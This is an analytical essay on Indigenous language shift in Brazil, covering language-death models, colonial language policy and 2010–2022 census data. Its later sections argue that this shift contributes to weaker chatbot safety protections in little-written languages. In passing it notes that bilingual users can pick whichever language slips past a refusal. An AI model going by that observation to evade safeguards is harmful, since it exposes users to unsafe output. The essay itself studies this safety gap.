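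Language shift usually begins outside the home. People tend to stop using the smaller language first in school, paid work and government, which are among the settings that linguists call domains. A Kaingang speaker who needs Portuguese for the clinic, the bank and the employer may still speak only Kaingang at home. But parents may start speaking Portuguese to their children if they were punished for speaking Kaingang at school, or if they think Portuguese will get their children better jobs. Grandparents then speak mostly Kaingang, parents speak both, and the children understand Kaingang but answer in Portuguese.

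At that point transmission has broken down, meaning that parents are no longer reliably passing the language on to their children as a first language. The number of speakers can stay high for decades afterwards. Suppose a language has 1,000 speakers spread evenly from age 0 to 70, and parents stop passing it on this year. If everyone lived to 70, it would still have about 500 speakers in 35 years, but none of them would be under 35. The speakers' ages are therefore a better warning of language loss than their total number.

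### The Abrams and Strogatz model

Daniel Abrams and Steven Strogatz put part of this process into an equation in *Modelling the dynamics of language death* (2003). They imagined a population in which everyone speaks one of two languages, and people switch towards the language with more speakers and higher status. *Microscopic and Macroscopic Simulation of Competition between Languages* gives the equation in this form:

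change in x over time = (1 − x) · xᵃ · s − x · (1 − x)ᵃ · (1 − s)

The variable x is the share of people who speak the first language. Its status, s, lies between 0 and 1 and reflects how useful or prestigious it is. The other language has status 1 − s. The exponent a sets how strongly people are drawn to the larger language. The first half of the equation gives the people who join the first language, and the second half gives those who leave it.

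The outcome depends on whether the exponent a is above or below 1. Suppose a language has 1 per cent of the population, so x is 0.01. If a is 0.5, xᵃ is 0.1, ten times the language's share, so the language attracts many people for its size and can survive. If a is 1.31, xᵃ is only about 0.0024, and the language loses more people than it gains unless its status is very high. Abrams and Strogatz found an average exponent of 1.31 when they fitted the model to records of languages such as Quechua, Welsh and Scottish Gaelic. *Modeling the life and death of competing languages* (2017) calls this bad news for minority languages, since it means that one language ends up with all the speakers.

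Which language that is depends on where the population starts. The tipping point is the share at which as many people join the language as leave it:

x ÷ (1 − x) = ((1 − s) ÷ s)^(1 ÷ (a − 1))

With a status of 0.4 and an exponent of 1.31, the right-hand side is 1.5 to the power of 3.23, or about 3.7. The tipping point is therefore about 3.7 speakers of the language for each speaker of the other, or about 79 per cent of the population. Below that share, the language declines until nobody speaks it, and above it, the other language disappears. The table gives the tipping point for other levels of status.

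| Status of the language | Share of people who must speak it to avoid decline |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.45 | 66% |
| 0.40 | 79% |
| 0.30 | 94% |
| 0.20 | 99% |

A small disadvantage in status therefore requires a large majority to offset it. These percentages are illustrative, because the exponent varied between the cases Abrams and Strogatz studied, with a standard deviation of 0.25. For a status of 0.4, the tipping point would be 67 per cent with an exponent of 1.56 and almost 100 per cent with an exponent of 1.06. They also inferred status from the curves themselves, so the model is better at describing a decline than at explaining it.

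### Bilinguals and geography

The main objection to the model is that it has no bilinguals. In the model, anyone who learns Portuguese immediately stops speaking Kaingang, but most people who learn a second language keep the first, at least for a time.

In *Interlinguistic similarity and language death dynamics*, Mira and Paredes (2005) tested this objection on Galician and Spanish in north-western Spain. Galician had much lower status than Spanish, but most people there ended up speaking both languages, while minorities spoke only one or the other. Mira and Paredes therefore added a bilingual group to the model and a number, k, that measures how similar the two languages are. When people take up the other language, a share k of them become bilingual and the rest abandon their old language.

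The revised model fitted the Galician record with an exponent of 1.5, a status of 0.26 for Galician and a k of 0.8. With the same exponent and status, the original model predicts that Galician would die out unless about 89 per cent of people spoke it. The revised model allows a stable bilingual population if the languages are similar enough.

This gives only limited reason for optimism in Brazil, because Galician and Spanish are closely related, while Portuguese and Tikúna are unrelated. Still, people can be bilingual in dissimilar languages. In the 2022 census, more than half of those who spoke an Indigenous language at home also used Portuguese there, though this does not show whether their grandchildren will still speak both.

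Adding bilinguals to the model does not always save the smaller language either. *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007) describes a version by Minett and Wang that includes bilinguals and treats children learning from their parents separately from adults learning from each other. One language still dies out unless someone intervenes once its speakers fall below a certain number. *Microscopic and Macroscopic Simulation* describes another variant, in which a language's status changes in response to events. This can keep a minority language such as French in Canada stable.

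Geography matters at least as much for Brazil. The basic equation assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Tikúna speakers make up less than 0.03 per cent of Brazil's population, so the equation would predict that the language soon disappears if it were applied to the whole country. But in a Tikúna village, nine in ten of a child's neighbours might speak Tikúna, and at that share the model predicts that the language will grow as long as its status is above about 0.34. *Modeling the life and death of competing languages* argues that minority languages are likely to disappear unless they stay out of the competition. Distance and legal control of land can keep a community partly out of it.

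### What predicts endangerment across the world

The model explains decline by only two factors, number of speakers and status. In *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity* (2021), Lindell Bromham and colleagues looked for more specific factors by comparing 6,511 languages on 51 possible predictors, including the number of first-language speakers, education policy, legal recognition, climate and roads.

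Languages were more endangered when they had fewer first-language speakers, and in areas with denser roads or more years of schooling. Contact with other languages did not predict endangerment by itself, which fits the long history of multilingualism on the upper Rio Negro. Roads may matter because they bring in settlers and take young people to towns, and schooling may matter because most schools teach in a national language.

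These are worldwide correlations, and the best combination of predictors explained only about a third of the variation in endangerment. A school that teaches in Xavante might have the opposite effect from one that punishes children for speaking it, but both count as years of schooling. Bromham and colleagues conclude that places with more schooling need bilingual education rather than less schooling. They expect that, without intervention, the rate of language loss will triple within 40 years and more than 1,500 languages will disappear by 2100.

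### From 1500 to the Directorate

The linguist Aryon Rodrigues estimated that about 1,200 languages were spoken in Brazil in 1500. Nobody counted them at the time, so he projected the number that early writers had recorded in one region onto the rest of the territory. Other estimates run from about 1,000 to 1,500. If Rodrigues's estimate is right, roughly 85 per cent of those languages have disappeared by linguists' current counts of 150 to 200, or 75 per cent by the broader census total.

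Much of this language loss came from the death of speakers. Estimates of the Indigenous population in 1500 usually start at two million. By the 1950s, according to the anthropologist Darcy Ribeiro, it had fallen below 100,000. Ribeiro also found that 87 of the 230 Indigenous groups known in 1900 no longer existed in 1957. Smallpox, measles, slave raids and war destroyed many communities before their members could shift to another language.

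Among the survivors, Tupi at first spread more than Portuguese. When the Portuguese arrived, peoples along much of the coast spoke closely related varieties of Tupi. Settlers learned Tupi because they were few and depended on Indigenous allies, labourers and wives. Jesuit missionaries preached in it, and in 1595 one of them, José de Anchieta, published a grammar whose title described Tupi as the most widely used language on the coast.

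This Tupi developed into the Língua Geral, or "general language", which had two main forms. Settlers in São Paulo, many of them the children of Portuguese men and Tupi women, carried one form inland on slaving and mining expeditions. The other spread through the Amazon from the seventeenth century. Missionaries there gathered people from many groups, who had no common language, into mission villages and taught them the Língua Geral. In 1689 the Portuguese Crown told missionaries in the region to teach it.

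The Língua Geral therefore caused language shift long before Portuguese did on the same scale. A child whose parents spoke two different Arawak languages might grow up in a mission speaking only the Língua Geral. It had the advantages that matter in the model, many speakers and the support of the Church, while Portuguese had the support of the state but few speakers.

The Crown then changed its policy because it wanted to break the power of the Jesuits and to have the Amazon's inhabitants count as Portuguese subjects, partly to support its claims against Spain. In May 1757 Francisco Xavier de Mendonça Furtado, the governor of Grão-Pará and Maranhão, issued the Directorate, a set of 95 rules for Indigenous villages. Missionaries had controlled the part of the Amazon he governed, and the rules put lay directors in charge of the villages instead.

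The Directorate called the Língua Geral an abominable and diabolical invention. It required a school in every village and forbade the directors to let children, or anyone else able to learn Portuguese, use the Língua Geral or their own language. The Crown extended the rules to the rest of Brazil in 1758 and expelled the Jesuits in 1759.

### How Portuguese replaced the Língua Geral

The ban worked slowly in the Amazon. Few villages had a teacher who spoke good Portuguese, and many settlers and officials used the Língua Geral. Decades after the Crown abolished the Directorate in 1798, travellers still needed the language along the Amazon's main rivers. José Ribamar Bessa Freire, a historian of the region's languages, argues in *Rio Babel* (2004) that Portuguese became dominant there only in the second half of the nineteenth century.

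By then the population had changed as well. The Cabanagem revolt in Pará (1835–1840) and its suppression killed some 30,000 to 40,000 people, many of them speakers of the Língua Geral. From the 1870s the rubber boom drew hundreds of thousands of migrants from the north-east, nearly all of them Portuguese speakers. Steamships and growing towns made Portuguese useful in places where people had rarely needed it.

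This sequence is consistent with the model. The Directorate lowered the status of the Língua Geral, but a language spoken by a large majority can survive a considerable loss of status. Low status mattered more once deaths and migration had removed that majority. However, the two causes cannot be separated using the historical record, and the language might have declined without the Directorate.

The southern Língua Geral died out by the early twentieth century. The Amazonian one has survived the shift to Portuguese and is now called Nheengatu, a name that means "good language" and dates from the nineteenth century. Most of its speakers live along the Rio Negro, where the Baré, the Warekena and some Baniwa adopted it in place of their own languages.

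Estimates of the number of Nheengatu speakers usually range from 6,000 to 10,000, but the 2022 census counted 13,070. Part of the difference may come from people who are relearning the language far from the Rio Negro. According to IBGE, Nheengatu had the most speakers of any Indigenous language in Ceará, on the north-eastern coast, in 2022, whereas Tremembé had the most in 2010. Several peoples in the north-east lost their languages long ago, and some now teach Nheengatu as part of their heritage. The census does not record how well people speak a language, so it counts a fluent elder and an adult learner who uses the language at home in the same way.

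The law has also shifted toward recognizing Indigenous languages. In 2002 São Gabriel da Cachoeira, a municipality on the upper Rio Negro, made Nheengatu, Tukano and Baniwa official alongside Portuguese. In 2023 Indigenous translators completed a Nheengatu version of the federal constitution, the first in any Indigenous language.

### Missions and schools in the twentieth century

Many peoples away from the main rivers had little contact with Portuguese until the twentieth century. In 1910 the government set up the Indian Protection Service, whose posts often had a school that taught in Portuguese. The Service aimed to turn Indigenous people into Brazilian farm workers, and teachers generally treated Indigenous languages as an obstacle.

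On the upper Rio Negro, the state left education largely to the Salesians, a Catholic order that arrived in the 1910s. The missionaries took children from their villages into boarding schools, taught them in Portuguese and punished them for speaking their own languages. This separated children from their parents and grandparents during the years when they would have learned most from them. The missionaries also pressed families to leave their communal longhouses, where children had grown up among several generations. The Salesians closed the boarding schools in the 1980s.

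Some missionary teaching used Indigenous languages instead of replacing them. The Summer Institute of Linguistics, an American Protestant organisation that began work in Brazil in the 1950s, designed alphabets, wrote primers and trained Indigenous teachers, mainly so that people could read the Bible in their own language. Its schools often used that language as a step towards Portuguese, but they also gave some languages their first substantial written texts.

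A 1973 statute provided for literacy teaching in each Indigenous group's language as well as in Portuguese. The 1988 constitution recognised Indigenous peoples' languages, customs, beliefs and rights to the lands they traditionally occupy. It also guaranteed their communities the use of their own languages in primary school, though many schools still lack teachers and books.

The pressure towards Portuguese has continued without a ban. Fernando Damasco, who manages IBGE's work on traditional territories, attributes the recent advance of Portuguese mainly to people's need for it at work, at school and in towns, which are much the same settings where language shift usually begins. He also mentions a lack of suitable education policies, and racism that led people to stop using their languages in public and then at home.

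### What the 2010 and 2022 censuses found

The 2010 and 2022 censuses allow the first national comparison of language use. The 2010 results cover people aged five and over, so the table uses that age group for both years. It shows the number of Indigenous people who spoke an Indigenous language at home and their share of all Indigenous people.

| | 2010 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers, whole country | 293,853 | 433,980 |
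| Speakers inside Indigenous Lands | 249,263 | 337,295 |
| Speakers outside Indigenous Lands | 44,590 | 96,685 |
| Share who speak one, whole country | 37.35% | 28.51% |
| Share inside Indigenous Lands | 57.35% | 63.22% |
| Share outside Indigenous Lands | 12.67% | 9.78% |

Peters and Loschi's announcement gives the correct national totals at the top, but later gives the same two numbers for speakers inside Indigenous Lands. The table follows IBGE's presentation of the results, which separates the two groups.

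Between the 2010 and 2022 censuses, the number of people who spoke an Indigenous language rose by 48 per cent. Their share of the Indigenous population fell by almost nine percentage points because the counted population nearly doubled, from 896,917 to 1,694,836. Births cannot explain that much growth in 12 years, and IBGE warns against reading it as purely demographic.

IBGE changed how it counted Indigenous people between the 2010 and 2022 censuses. Both asked everyone for their colour or race, with "Indigenous" as one of the answers. In 2010 census workers also asked people in Indigenous Lands who had given another answer whether they considered themselves Indigenous, which added 78,954 people, or 8.8 per cent of the Indigenous total. In 2022 they extended this question to many other places where Indigenous people were known or thought likely to live. That year it added 27.6 per cent of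 the Indigenous total, and 41.5 per cent of those outside Indigenous Lands.

Without the people added by the wider question, the count would still have risen by about 50 per cent. IBGE had also mapped Indigenous communities better and worked with Indigenous organisations to encourage people to take part. More people were also willing to identify as Indigenous, after years in which many had hidden it to avoid racism. The Kokama count rose from 11,274 to 64,327, which Damasco attributes to better community organisation, a better survey and earlier migration from Peru.

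Most of the additional people lived outside Indigenous Lands, where few speak an Indigenous language. The percentages in the table imply that the population aged five and over grew by 23 per cent inside the lands, from about 435,000 to 534,000, and almost tripled outside them, from about 352,000 to 989,000.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. In 2010, 55 per cent of Indigenous people in this age group lived inside the lands, compared with 35 per cent in 2022. If the 2022 rates of language use had applied to the 2010 mix, the national share would have been:

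0.55 × 63.22 + 0.45 × 9.78 ≈ 39 per cent

That is slightly above the 37.35 per cent of 2010. The national share therefore fell because of a change in where the counted population lived, and the fall is not evidence that people who spoke an Indigenous language in 2010 had stopped speaking it by 2022.

The drop in the share of speakers outside Indigenous lands, from 12.67 to 9.78 per cent, is harder to interpret. The population there grew by about 637,000 and the number of speakers by 52,095, so speakers made up about 8 per cent of the net increase. Newly counted Portuguese speakers could account for the whole decline. But some families who moved to towns surely switched to Portuguese, and the totals cannot show how many.

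### Did Indigenous languages gain ground inside the lands?

Two increases inside Indigenous Lands look encouraging but may reflect better record-keeping. The share of people there who speak an Indigenous language rose from 57.35 to 63.22 per cent, and the share who do not speak Portuguese at home rose from 28.85 to 30.96 per cent. Nationally, the latter share fell from 17.49 to 11.93 per cent.

In 2010 about 44,000 people inside Indigenous lands, or 10 per cent, had no recorded answer on whether they spoke Portuguese, compared with about 0.5 per cent in 2022. IBGE included these missing cases in the 2010 population when it calculated the percentages, which lowered every share for that year. The table shows the shares without them. The recalculated shares for Indigenous languages rest on the assumption that nearly all the missing answers came from inside the lands, as they did for Portuguese.

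| Inside Indigenous Lands, aged five and over | 2010, as published | 2010, missing answers left out | 2022, missing answers left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks an Indigenous language at home | 57% | 63–64% | 63–64% |
| Does not speak Portuguese at home | 29% | 32% | 31% |
| Speaks Portuguese at home | 61% | 68% | 69% |

On this calculation, the share barely changed in 12 years. But the people with missing answers may have differed from the rest. If all of them spoke an Indigenous language, the true share in 2010 was about 67 per cent and has since fallen, but if none did, it was 57 per cent and has risen. The censuses therefore do not show whether the share of speakers inside the lands rose or fell.

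Results for individual lands also suggest a problem with the 2010 data. In the Awa land in Maranhão, the share of speakers rose by 87 percentage points. Most of the Awa Guajá have had contact with outsiders only since the 1970s and speak their own language, so most of them are very unlikely to have learned it between the two censuses. In Tenharim do Igarapé Preto, in Amazonas, the share fell by 80 points, which is also too fast for language shift, since that normally takes generations.

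Across all the lands that IBGE compared, the share of Indigenous-language speakers rose by more than 25 percentage points in 55 lands and fell by more than 25 points in 27. The share of Portuguese speakers rose by more than 25 points in 98 lands and fell by more than 25 points in 42. Missing answers in 2010 could push both shares up. Some communities may also have become more bilingual.

IBGE also changed the set of Indigenous lands between the two censuses, adding 72 and dropping four. It recommends using only the 501 lands in both censuses to study population change. The added lands held about 5 per cent of the Indigenous people living in Indigenous lands in 2022, so they probably had a modest effect on the totals.

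The figures on Portuguese also need care. The census counted Brazilian Sign Language as Portuguese, and it counted people who used neither because of illness or disability as not speaking Portuguese. The number of people aged five and over who spoke no Portuguese at home rose from about 138,000 in 2010 to 181,641 in 2022. Their national share fell, but there are now more people who may need a service in an Indigenous language.

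### Children, land and the peoples whose languages are shrinking

The census does not measure language transmission directly, and its data on speakers' ages are the closest substitute. People who speak only an Indigenous language at home are mostly young. Within Indigenous lands, those who also speak Portuguese outnumber them from about the 15-to-19 age group onward. The most likely explanation is that many children learn the Indigenous language first and add Portuguese at school or work, becoming bilingual but not yet shifting to Portuguese.

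The median age of Indigenous-language speakers is 21, compared with 25 for all Indigenous people. If parents had widely stopped passing on their languages, speakers would be older than other Indigenous people. But most speakers live in Indigenous Lands, where families tend to have more children, so the lower median age doesn't rule out language loss in particular communities.

Comparing the size of a people with the number who speak its language is a rough way to find such communities. The table does this for 12 peoples, using the 2022 census. For languages not on IBGE's list of the ten largest, it gives an upper limit.

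| People | Members | Speakers of the language, per 100 members | Members living in Indigenous Lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tukano | 10,459 | 119 | 33% |
| Yanomami | 21,975 | 87 | 94% |
| Xavante | 25,360 | 86 | 80% |
| Guarani Kaiowá | 50,034 | 77 | 70% |
| Guajajara | 38,244 | 76 | 80% |
| Tikúna | 74,061 | 70 | 71% |
| Kaingang | 45,840 | 60 | 74% |
| Sateré-Mawé | 28,774 | 54 | 51% |
| Munduruku | 32,896 | 39 | 50% |
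| Terena | 44,667 | under 28 | 49% |
| Makuxí | 53,446 | under 24 | 68% |
| Kokama | 64,327 | under 20 | 13% |

The ratios of speakers to members are approximate because the member counts include babies, while the speaker counts include only people aged two or older, who may belong to another people. Tukano has more speakers than the Tukano people have members because other peoples speak it too. Some neighbouring peoples, such as the Tariana, have largely shifted from their own languages to Tukano, so language shift in Brazil still does not always lead to Portuguese.

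Peoples with most of their members in Indigenous Lands generally have a larger share of speakers. This is partly because of the same change in who was counted, since the Kokama and Munduruku gained many members outside the lands between the censuses. But living in an Indigenous Land doesn't guarantee that a language survives. Two-thirds of the Makuxí live in an Indigenous Land in Roraima, yet fewer than a quarter of all Makuxí speak the language at home. The Kaingang have a larger share of members in Indigenous Lands than the Tikúna, but a smaller share of speakers. Their lands lie among the farms and towns of southern Brazil, where Portuguese is much harder to avoid than on the upper Amazon.

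## The argument from language shift to the safety gap

A Kaingang speaker who sits exams, fills in forms and answers work messages in Portuguese produces Portuguese text, even if the family speaks only Kaingang at home. Language models learn from such text, so the history of language shift could help explain why chatbots' protections miss Brazil's Indigenous languages. The full argument has five premises:

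1. Portuguese takes over the settings in which people write.
2. Language models learn from writing, so they learn little of a language that people rarely write.
3. Developers train and test refusals in languages with plenty of text, users and annotators.
4. Protections are therefore weakest in the languages that have lost the most ground to Portuguese.
5. Speakers who get poor answers in their own language use Portuguese instead, which deepens the gap.

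Premises 1, 2 and 5 are causal claims. Premise 3 also describes a cause of the gap, but developers' choices only resemble language shift, because developers and parents favour large languages for separate reasons. Premise 4 is a conclusion from the others, and it fits Brazil less well than it first appears to.

### Portuguese in the settings where people write

Language shift usually begins at school and work, where people do much of their writing, so writing in a language can decline while nearly everyone in the community still speaks it.

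Norwegian has two official written forms, Bokmål and Nynorsk. About seven people use Bokmål for every one who uses Nynorsk, but in *Digital Language Death*, Kornai (2013) found 1,620 million words of Bokmål on Norwegian websites and 26 million of Nynorsk, a ratio of 62 to one. Public bodies publish in both forms, so the imbalance in what ordinary people write must be even larger.

The effect may be unusually large in Norway, because the two written forms of Norwegian are so similar that anyone who reads one can read the other, whereas a Kaingang speaker has to learn Portuguese before switching to it.

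The premise also assumes that these languages had writing for Portuguese to displace. Many peoples had no alphabet for their language until missionaries or linguists designed one in the twentieth century, when most of the writing around them was already in Portuguese. Their languages have little text mainly because people began writing them recently.

A small language can gain written uses while Portuguese advances in daily life. Since 2021 a line of smartphones has offered menus in Kaingang and Nheengatu, and the federal Programa Língua Indígena Viva no Direito is translating the constitution into Kaiowá, Kaingang and Tikúna. Such translations can also provide training text. Carraro and colleagues assembled the largest collection of Portuguese–Nheengatu translations so far, with about 120,000 words of Nheengatu for training, and 35 per cent of those words came from an earlier translation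 of the constitution.

### How much writing a model needs

Language models learn from text, but they now need less of it than they used to. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes translation models from Meta that cover more than 1,600 languages. The paper estimates that AI could previously understand about 200 languages well enough to translate from them, and that these models raise the number to over 400. Results for the other languages are better than nothing but often poor.

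The models can translate from all 1,600 languages to some degree, but into only about 1,200. Reading a small language is easier for a model than writing it. A chatbot that could read a harmful request in Kaingang but not write Kaingang might answer in Portuguese, and a bilingual user could act on the answer. Refusals therefore need to work as soon as a model can read a language, even if it cannot yet write it.

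Speech can also become training text. Carraro and colleagues added transcribed conversations, dictionary examples and schoolbooks to the training material for their Nheengatu translator. They measured its output with chrF++, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how many letter sequences and words match a human translation. Scores on spoken Nheengatu rose by 24 to 27 points, while scores on written text barely changed. A community with few books could therefore supply useful material if its members agreed to be recorded and someone had time to transcribe the recordings.

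Kornai expected the lack of a standard spelling to be a serious obstacle, since tools such as spellcheckers depend on one. Nheengatu has at least four spelling traditions, and words with more than one spelling make up 70 per cent of the running text in Carraro and colleagues' collection. When they unified the spelling, translation quality did not measurably improve. Irregular spelling may therefore hinder language models less than it hindered older software, though this is one experiment with one language.

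### Why developers choose large languages

Speaker numbers alone do not explain which languages get technology. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) compares two official languages of similar size. One had 29 million native speakers and 2 million Wikipedia articles, while the other had 18 million speakers and 5,500.

"The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World" sorted almost 2,500 languages into six classes by how many Wikipedia pages and labelled training or test datasets each one had. The top class had 7 languages, including English and Spanish, with 2.5 billion speakers. The bottom class had 2,191 languages, with about a billion speakers and almost no material.

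Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021) found in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* that the estimated GDP of a language's speakers predicts the number of research papers on that language considerably better than the number of speakers does. Because languages with more speakers usually have a larger combined GDP, the study cannot fully separate the two factors. It also counts papers, which are an imperfect guide to what companies build.

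Blasi and colleagues found that the number of languages in a paper did not predict how often other researchers cited it, so someone who adds Kaingang to a test takes on extra work with no obvious benefit to their career.

Even tests for neglected languages tend to cover very large ones. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested 12 South Asian languages that have little training text for their size. Together they have more than 1.2 billion speakers. The average, 100 million per language, is nearly 2,000 times the number of Tikúna speakers in Brazil.

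But developers also make choices that neither wealth nor speaker numbers would predict. Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, counted the models for each language on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, had as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. Latin and Old English also had more than their speaker numbers would suggest, which Occhini and colleagues attribute to academic prestige and copyright-free texts. In 2013, Microsoft released a translator for Klingon, a language invented for *Star Trek*, when it had none for Somali or Igbo.

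These cases show a limit of the comparison with language shift. Like the people in the Abrams and Strogatz model, developers often favour the language with more speakers and higher status. But parents who stop speaking Kaingang to their children make it harder for those children to pass the language on, while a developer who leaves Kaingang out of one AI model can include it in the next. The tipping points in the Abrams and Strogatz model therefore don't show when a language becomes too small for developers to cover.

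### Is safety weakest where shift has gone furthest?

This does not follow, because the languages in Brazil that have lost the most ground to Portuguese often aren't the ones with the least text. Nheengatu has lost far more ground than Yanomami, but it has a constitution, dictionaries and a collection of grammatically analysed sentences, and probably has more text that a developer could use.

Yoruba is another counterexample. It has tens of millions of speakers, but Anyanwu and colleagues found that the protections chatbots learn in English carry over to it poorly.

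Where language shift is complete, hardly anyone needs protection in the old language. A Baré teenager who speaks only Portuguese writes to a chatbot in Portuguese and gets whatever protection it offers in that language. The safety gap matters most for languages that many people still speak but few write, and shift has hardly begun among speakers of some of these.

A better version of the premise is that protections are weakest in the languages with the least usable text, and that language shift is one of several reasons for the shortage. The others include small populations, recent contact with outsiders and a preference for oral communication. Past language shift therefore predicts the safety gap only to the extent that it predicts how much usable text a language has.

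### Do poor answers push people towards Portuguese?

Joshi and colleagues suggest that a lack of technology could lead speakers of neglected languages to switch to well-supported ones, but they do not test this. The best evidence so far concerns English.

In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) analysed 686,722 conversations between 54,841 regular users and Microsoft's Copilot from April to September 2024. In Africa and Asia, the share of users who wrote mainly in English was larger than the estimated share of the population who knew English. In Europe and the Americas, it was generally smaller.

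They also compared models' scores in each language on a multilingual exam with how often people used that language in the conversations. People rarely used languages in which models averaged below about 65 per cent, including some with very many speakers. Above that level, use rose with the score. Models averaged 41 per cent across the five African languages on the exam, and African languages were almost absent from the conversations.

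This fits the idea that people abandon a language that a chatbot handles badly, but Daepp and Slaughter point out that their study cannot show causes. Schooling was the most common use in most countries, especially poor ones, and many African schools teach in English. A Nigerian student with homework in English may write to a chatbot in English however good its Yoruba is. A Kaingang student in Brazil with homework in Portuguese could do the same with Portuguese.

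The study also provides almost no information about Brazil's Indigenous languages, because it sampled at most 250 users per country. Even if Tikúna speakers used Copilot as often as other Brazilians, a random sample of 250 would have only about a 1 in 16 chance of including one.

People who get poor answers might also stop using chatbots. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) compares AI use in 147 countries and economies. Where the main national language had little digital text, 9.9 per cent of working-age people used AI, compared with 21.3 per cent elsewhere. Most of this difference reflects income, internet access and similar factors. After adjusting for them, the paper estimates that language reduced the share of users by 2.1 percentage points, or about a fifth of the actual level, though the plausible range is wide, from 4 to 38 per cent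 of that level. The study counts Brazil as well-resourced because its main language is Portuguese, so the estimate leaves out the effect on speakers of its Indigenous languages.

Using Portuguese with a chatbot is also a much smaller step than raising children in it. On the multilingual upper Rio Negro, for example, a chatbot could become one more setting where people use Portuguese. Pinhanez and colleagues are more worried about teenagers, who often lose interest in their own language just as they become interested in the digital world. They also say that people forget a language more easily if they cannot read and write it. If they are right, a chatbot that works only in Portuguese could speed up language shift a little, but nobody has measured this.

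If Kaingang speakers write to chatbots in Portuguese, companies receive few Kaingang conversations to use for training or tests, and may conclude that nobody wants chatbots in Kaingang. The speakers who switch probably get better protections in Portuguese. The switch can therefore widen the safety gap between the two languages while reducing the number of people affected by it.

### Three predictions

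If the argument is sound, three things should be true:

- Support for Brazil's Indigenous languages grows in absolute terms, but they fall further behind Portuguese.
- The gap falls hardest on people who speak no Portuguese.
- Coverage depends more on official status and written use than on the number of speakers.

Model counts on Hugging Face fit this prediction. Occhini and colleagues report that English gained up to 50,000 models in a year, while poorly served languages, such as Kuanyama in Namibia and Angola, gained about four each. They conclude that the divide is widening at an unprecedented rate.

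These counts probably overstate the divide that users experience. As Occhini and colleagues acknowledge, English already has so many capable models that another one adds little. Gaining four models can also be rapid growth for a language that had two.

The prediction is likely to hold for the amount of text and the number of models, but it could well fail for refusals, because a refusal rate cannot rise above 100 per cent. Once a chatbot refuses nearly all harmful requests in Portuguese, any improvement in Tikúna narrows the gap. The gap between English and the African languages that Akinode and colleagues tested shrank in this way from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2.

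People who speak no Portuguese cannot switch languages when a chatbot fails them, so the prediction looks almost certain to be right for them. But many of them may not use chatbots. Peters and Loschi report that 32 per cent of Indigenous people aged 15 and over who speak only an Indigenous language at home cannot read or write, compared with 15 per cent of those who also speak Portuguese there.

The prediction therefore depends on which harm one measures. People who don't speak Portuguese probably miss out most on useful help, such as a clear answer about a child's fever. Bilingual people may get harmful answers more often, since they have more access to chatbots and can choose whichever language gets past a refusal. A survey of chatbot use in Indigenous Lands, with results for each language group, could show whether this is right. The pattern could change quickly if voice chatbots start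 to work in these languages.

### Official status, writing and numbers of speakers

Worldwide evidence for the remaining prediction is mixed. Among languages with at least one model, Occhini and colleagues found that speaker numbers explained only about 30 per cent of the variation in how many models a language had. On their estimate, a language with ten times as many speakers had about twice as many models. They also found that all but a few of the 116 languages with the most models were official languages of states or international bodies.

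In an analysis of many factors together, the clear predictors were having a Bible translation, the number of speakers and the amount of data in two large collections. Official status was included but was not a clear predictor. It may matter mainly because governments publish a lot of text, in which case it would add little once the analysis accounts for the amount of text.

Kornai's earlier study suggests a similar conclusion. Kornai trained a program on clear examples of languages that people do and do not use online, then applied it to more than 8,000 languages. The best predictor was linguists' existing rating of how secure each language was, followed by the quality of its Wikipedia and then its number of native speakers. That rating partly measures official status, because its top levels require use in government or education.

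Official status is not enough, however. Mandinka has 1.35 million speakers and, according to Kornai, official status in Senegal and The Gambia. But fewer than 1 per cent of its speakers could read and write it, and an attempt to start a Mandinka Wikipedia had attracted no native speakers.

Kornai concluded in 2013 that fewer than 5 per cent of languages could still establish themselves online. At the time, Google Translate typically needed about a billion words of text in a language, and *Omnilingual MT* shows how far that requirement has fallen. But Kornai asked whether speakers write to each other online, which a translation system does not ensure.

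The table compares Paraguayan Guarani with seven Indigenous languages of Brazil. The speaker numbers are from the 2022 census, except those for Paraguayan Guarani and Guarani Mbya, which are estimates that Pinhanez and colleagues give. NLLB-200 is a translation model that Meta released in 2022 for about 200 languages. The Google Translate column describes the service after its large expansion in 2024.

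| Language | Speakers | Official status | Bible translation | Own Wikipedia | NLLB-200 | Google Translate | Safety test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraguayan Guarani | 6.5 million | Paraguay | Whole Bible | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tikúna | 51,978 | State of Amazonas | At least New Testament | None found | No | No | None found |
| Guarani Kaiowá | 38,658 | One municipality (Tacuru) | At least New Testament | None found | No | No | None found |
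| Guajajara | 29,212 | None found | At least New Testament | None found | No | No | None found |
| Kaingang | 27,482 | None found | At least New Testament | None found | No | No | None found |
| Nheengatu | 13,070 | São Gabriel da Cachoeira; Amazonas | At least New Testament | None found | No | No | None found |
| Tukano | 12,435 | São Gabriel da Cachoeira; Amazonas | At least New Testament | None found | No | No | None found |
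| Guarani Mbya | About 6,000 | None found | At least New Testament | None found | No | No | None found |

Municipalities pass their own language laws, so the official-status column may be incomplete. The two safety tests listed for Paraguayan Guarani, *Minionese* and the 2023 test of GPT-4, most likely used that variety.

Official status in Brazil has not led to support in these translation systems. In August 2026, more than two decades after São Gabriel da Cachoeira made Nheengatu official, Carraro and colleagues found it still missing from Google Translate, NLLB-200 and even *Omnilingual MT*, which covers 1,600 languages. A municipality can require its own offices to use a language, but it has little influence over which languages a company in California supports.

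All seven Brazilian languages have a New Testament, but that has not been enough either. Because none of them lacks one, the table cannot show whether it helps. Some of the seven may be among the 1,600 languages of *Omnilingual MT*, which Alastruey and colleagues tested largely on Bible translations.

Paraguayan Guarani has an advantage in almost every column, so the table cannot show which advantage matters. It has national official status and a Wikipedia, but it also has more than 100 times as many speakers as Tikúna. According to MercoPress, Google added Guarani to its translator together with Aymara and Quechua. Those two languages also have millions of speakers and official status.

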